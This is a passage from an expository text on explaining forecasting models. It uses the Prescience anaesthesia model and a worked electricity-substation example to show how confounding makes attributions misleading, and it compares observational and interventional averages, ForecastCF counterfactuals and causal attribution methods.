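Prescience shows how an accurate attribution can suggest the wrong action. Anaesthetists control the share of oxygen in the gas that a patient breathes. In the model, the risk of hypoxaemia rises when this share is below 40 per cent, as expected, but also when it is high. Lundberg and colleagues suggest confounding, in which a third factor influences both the oxygen setting and the risk. The obvious candidate is the patient's condition, because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble.

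A display that listed "high oxygen" as raising the risk would describe the model correctly, but an anaesthetist who responded by turning the oxygen down could harm the patient.

The hospital was another such input, with a strong influence on the predicted risk at the start of an operation. One of the two hospitals is a major trauma centre, and trauma patients are more prone to hypoxaemia. Moving a patient from the trauma centre to the other hospital would lower the predicted risk but would not make the patient less prone to hypoxaemia.

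Past treatment can also hide a danger. If doctors nearly always rescue a certain kind of patient in time, the recorded outcomes are good, and a model trained on them learns that such patients are at low risk. A ward that relaxed its care because of the low score would remove the treatment that had made the score low. Lundberg and colleagues cite a proposal to drop treated cases from the training data, but they couldn't identify every intervention in theirs. They therefore define their forecast as the risk under standard care. They hope the explanations will let anaesthetists notice when a score depends on their own actions, but they did not test this.

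A small calculation for the substation shows how the sign of an effect can reverse. Suppose half of all evenings are frosty, with a demand of 80 MW, and half are mild, with a demand of 60 MW. Controllers move 5 MW to the neighbour on 80 per cent of the frosty evenings and, for maintenance, on 20 per cent of the mild ones.

| | Frosty evenings | Mild evenings | Average in the records | Average with both kinds of weather weighted equally |
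|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW moved | 75 MW | 55 MW | 71 MW | 65 MW |
| Nothing moved | 80 MW | 60 MW | 64 MW | 70 MW |

In the records, load is 7 MW higher on evenings with a transfer than on other evenings. A forecaster trained on the transfers but not the weather would learn that moving customers away raises the load, and its attributions would faithfully reflect what it learned. Weighting the two kinds of weather equally gives the correct effect of a transfer, a 5 MW reduction.

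### Causes inside the computer and outside it

The two averages in the table correspond to two quantities that the theory of causality keeps apart. For an action *a* and other conditions *w*, such as the weather, they are

observed: Σ P(*w* | *a*) · E[ *Y* | *a*, *w* ]

after intervening: Σ P(*w*) · E[ *Y* | *a*, *w* ]

where *Y* is the outcome and the sums run over all values of *w*. Only the weights differ. The first uses the conditions under which people happened to take the action, and the second uses the conditions as they normally occur. The second formula gives the effect of the action only if *w* includes every common cause of the action and the outcome.

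*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) applies this distinction to Shapley values, treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so the software should fill in absent inputs independently of the known ones. This is a causal argument for the explanations that Chen and colleagues call "true to the model".

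Janzing and colleagues explicitly rule out reading SHAP values as real-world effects. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and their causal claim covers only the numbers, not relations in "the real world outside the computer". The formula for interventions always works inside the computer because only the inputs influence the output, but in the real world the quantity that a model predicts may even cause one of its inputs.

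The controller has already seen both sides of this distinction. Setting the temperature feed back to its usual value lowered the forecast from 78 to 65 MW, as a causal reading of the model implies. Moving customers lowered the load reading, which also lowered a later forecast to 74.5 MW, but demand did not change.

Testing an explanation against the model can't show what an action would do. Lundberg and colleagues checked their attributions by replacing an input with typical values and rerunning Prescience. The changes in output agreed well with the attributions, with an R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the oxygen share. Yet high values of the oxygen share misleadingly raised the predicted risk, because the model had learned from confounded records.

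Better attribution methods don't remove the problem either. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* says explanations should recover the graph of dependencies that the trained model has learned between past values and forecasts. It contrasts this with causal discovery, which looks for dependencies in the data. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) examines when the effect of changing a model's input can be interpreted causally, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measures of feature importance need causal context.

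This objection applies to choosing a remedy, and much less to the earlier steps. A controller who uses attributions to pick which meter to inspect needs a causal account of the forecaster's calculation.

### Counterfactual forecasts

A counterfactual explanation answers a question closer to the operator's: what would have had to be different for the alarm not to sound? Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, developed a method for this called ForecastCF. The user sets a lower and an upper bound for each step of the forecast. The program then alters the past values of the series, a little at a time, until the forecast lies between the bounds. At each round it minimises

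Σ ( | *f*(*x**) − α | + | β − *f*(*x**) | )

where *x** is the altered past, *f* the forecaster, and α and β the bounds. The sum covers only the forecast steps that are still outside the bounds, so steps that already comply no longer pull on the result. The search follows the forecaster's gradients, which rules out boosted trees, and it stops after at most 100 rounds.

One test of ForecastCF used the blood pressure of 1,035 heart patients in intensive care, with forecasters predicting the next eight hours from the previous 24. With ForecastCF's altered readings, 89 to 94 per cent of the forecast hours fell within the desired range, depending on the forecaster. Using the closest example from the training data put 48 to 67 per cent in range, and shifting the whole series by a fixed percentage put 38 to 55 per cent in range. ForecastCF also left 62 to 85 per cent of the readings almost unchanged.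 It did less well on share prices, with 56 to 93 per cent of steps in range, and on a set of banking series it did worse the further the desired forecast was from the original level.

Wang and colleagues call the results "potentially actionable", but a nurse can't change yesterday's blood pressure. Their own example takes 14 days of a product's sales and finds an altered history that would make the forecast for the next 12 days rise. They propose marketing campaigns and price changes to bring such a history about, but those 14 days are over by the time anyone makes the forecast. A retailer could try the pattern in the coming weeks, but sales raised by a discount may fall back afterwards, and the forecaster has mostly seen rises with other causes. The reported percentages also measure how often the forecaster's output moved into range, not what happened to patients or shoppers.

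Counterfactuals are more useful for deciding whether an alarm is real, because they show how large an input error would have to be to explain it. At the substation, the smallest change in yesterday's load that would bring the forecast down to 75 MW is from 80 to 74 MW. A meter accurate to 1 MW can't be off by that much unless it is broken. The smallest change in temperature that would do the same is two degrees, and a next-day temperature forecast can easily be wrong by that much. If the alarm is false, the most likely cause is therefore an error in the weather forecast, which makes it a better place for the controller to check first than the load, even though the load has the larger attribution, at 13 MW against 10.

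ForecastCF handles only a single series, so it could produce the first of these answers but not the second. Wang and colleagues named extending it to several variables and to covariates as the next step, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) takes up that problem. With covariates, the program can also limit its search to inputs that somebody controls over the coming days, such as a planned promotion or a ventilator setting, so that a person could carry out the answer. The answer would still predict only the model's output. If the model had learned that high oxygen goes with danger, the program would recommend less oxygen.

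### Models that include the action

To predict the effect of an action, a developer has to give the model the action as an input and account for the reasons people took it in the past. At the substation, the developer needs records of both the transfers and the weather, including enough frosty evenings with and without a transfer to compare. If the controllers had moved customers on every frosty evening, no method could separate the effect of the transfers from that of the frost using the records alone. In medicine there are more reasons for acting, and some go unrecorded. For example, an anaesthetist may react to the colour of a patient's skin. Randomised trials are therefore stronger evidence than any analysis of records, because chance decides who receives the treatment.

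People can sometimes calculate the effect of an action instead of learning it from data. Moving 5 MW of customers off a transformer cuts its load by 5 MW, whatever the forecaster has learned, so the controller can combine an ordinary forecast with a standard engineering calculation. One patient's response to deeper breaths can't be calculated this way, so a clinic that wants software to recommend treatments has to deal with confounding.

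Causal models can also improve the diagnosis. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) points out that ordinary feature attribution explains a fixed scoring rule through its inputs, whereas an incident may have changed the system that produces those inputs. Its method needs a causal diagram of which variables influence which. It builds mixtures of the system's states before and during the incident, taking some components from the incident and the rest from normal operation, and follows the diagram to work out the consequences of each mixture. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in the score among the components.

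The 78 MW forecast can serve as a simplified illustration. Suppose yesterday was as cold as tomorrow will be, and that until this winter yesterday's load followed the rule 50 + 2*C*, the link from an earlier example. With *C* at 12 the old rule gives 74 MW, but the meter read 80, which fits 50 + 2.5*C*. Perhaps more homes now have heat pumps. Two things may have changed, the weather and the way the load responds to it:

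| What takes its new state | Yesterday's load | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 MW | 55 MW |
| The weather | 74 MW | 75 MW |
| The response to cold | 62.5 MW | 56.25 MW |
| Both | 80 MW | 78 MW |

Averaged over both orders, the weather accounts for 20.9 MW of the 23 MW rise and the changed response for 2.1 MW. Ordinary SHAP values attributed 13 MW to yesterday's load and 10 MW to the cold. Both sets of attributions add up to 23 MW, and each correctly answers a different question. But the cold itself caused most of yesterday's high load, and the causal version attributes that part to the weather.

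This version is also easier to act on. Most of the overload will go away with the frost, so a temporary transfer is enough for tomorrow. The changed response is small, but it takes the load from exactly 75 MW to over the limit. It will return with every cold spell, so it concerns whoever plans the substation's next transformer.

The answer depends on the accuracy of the diagram and of the estimate of what has changed. A single reading that is 6 MW above the old rule might be chance, and new data are always scarce just after an alarm. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* tries to address this difficulty. Its method computes the division exactly, in time that grows with the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the number of sensors multiplies the work by about 16. This is far less work than checking every combination. Drawing a correct diagram for a plant with hundreds of sensors is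 probably the harder part.
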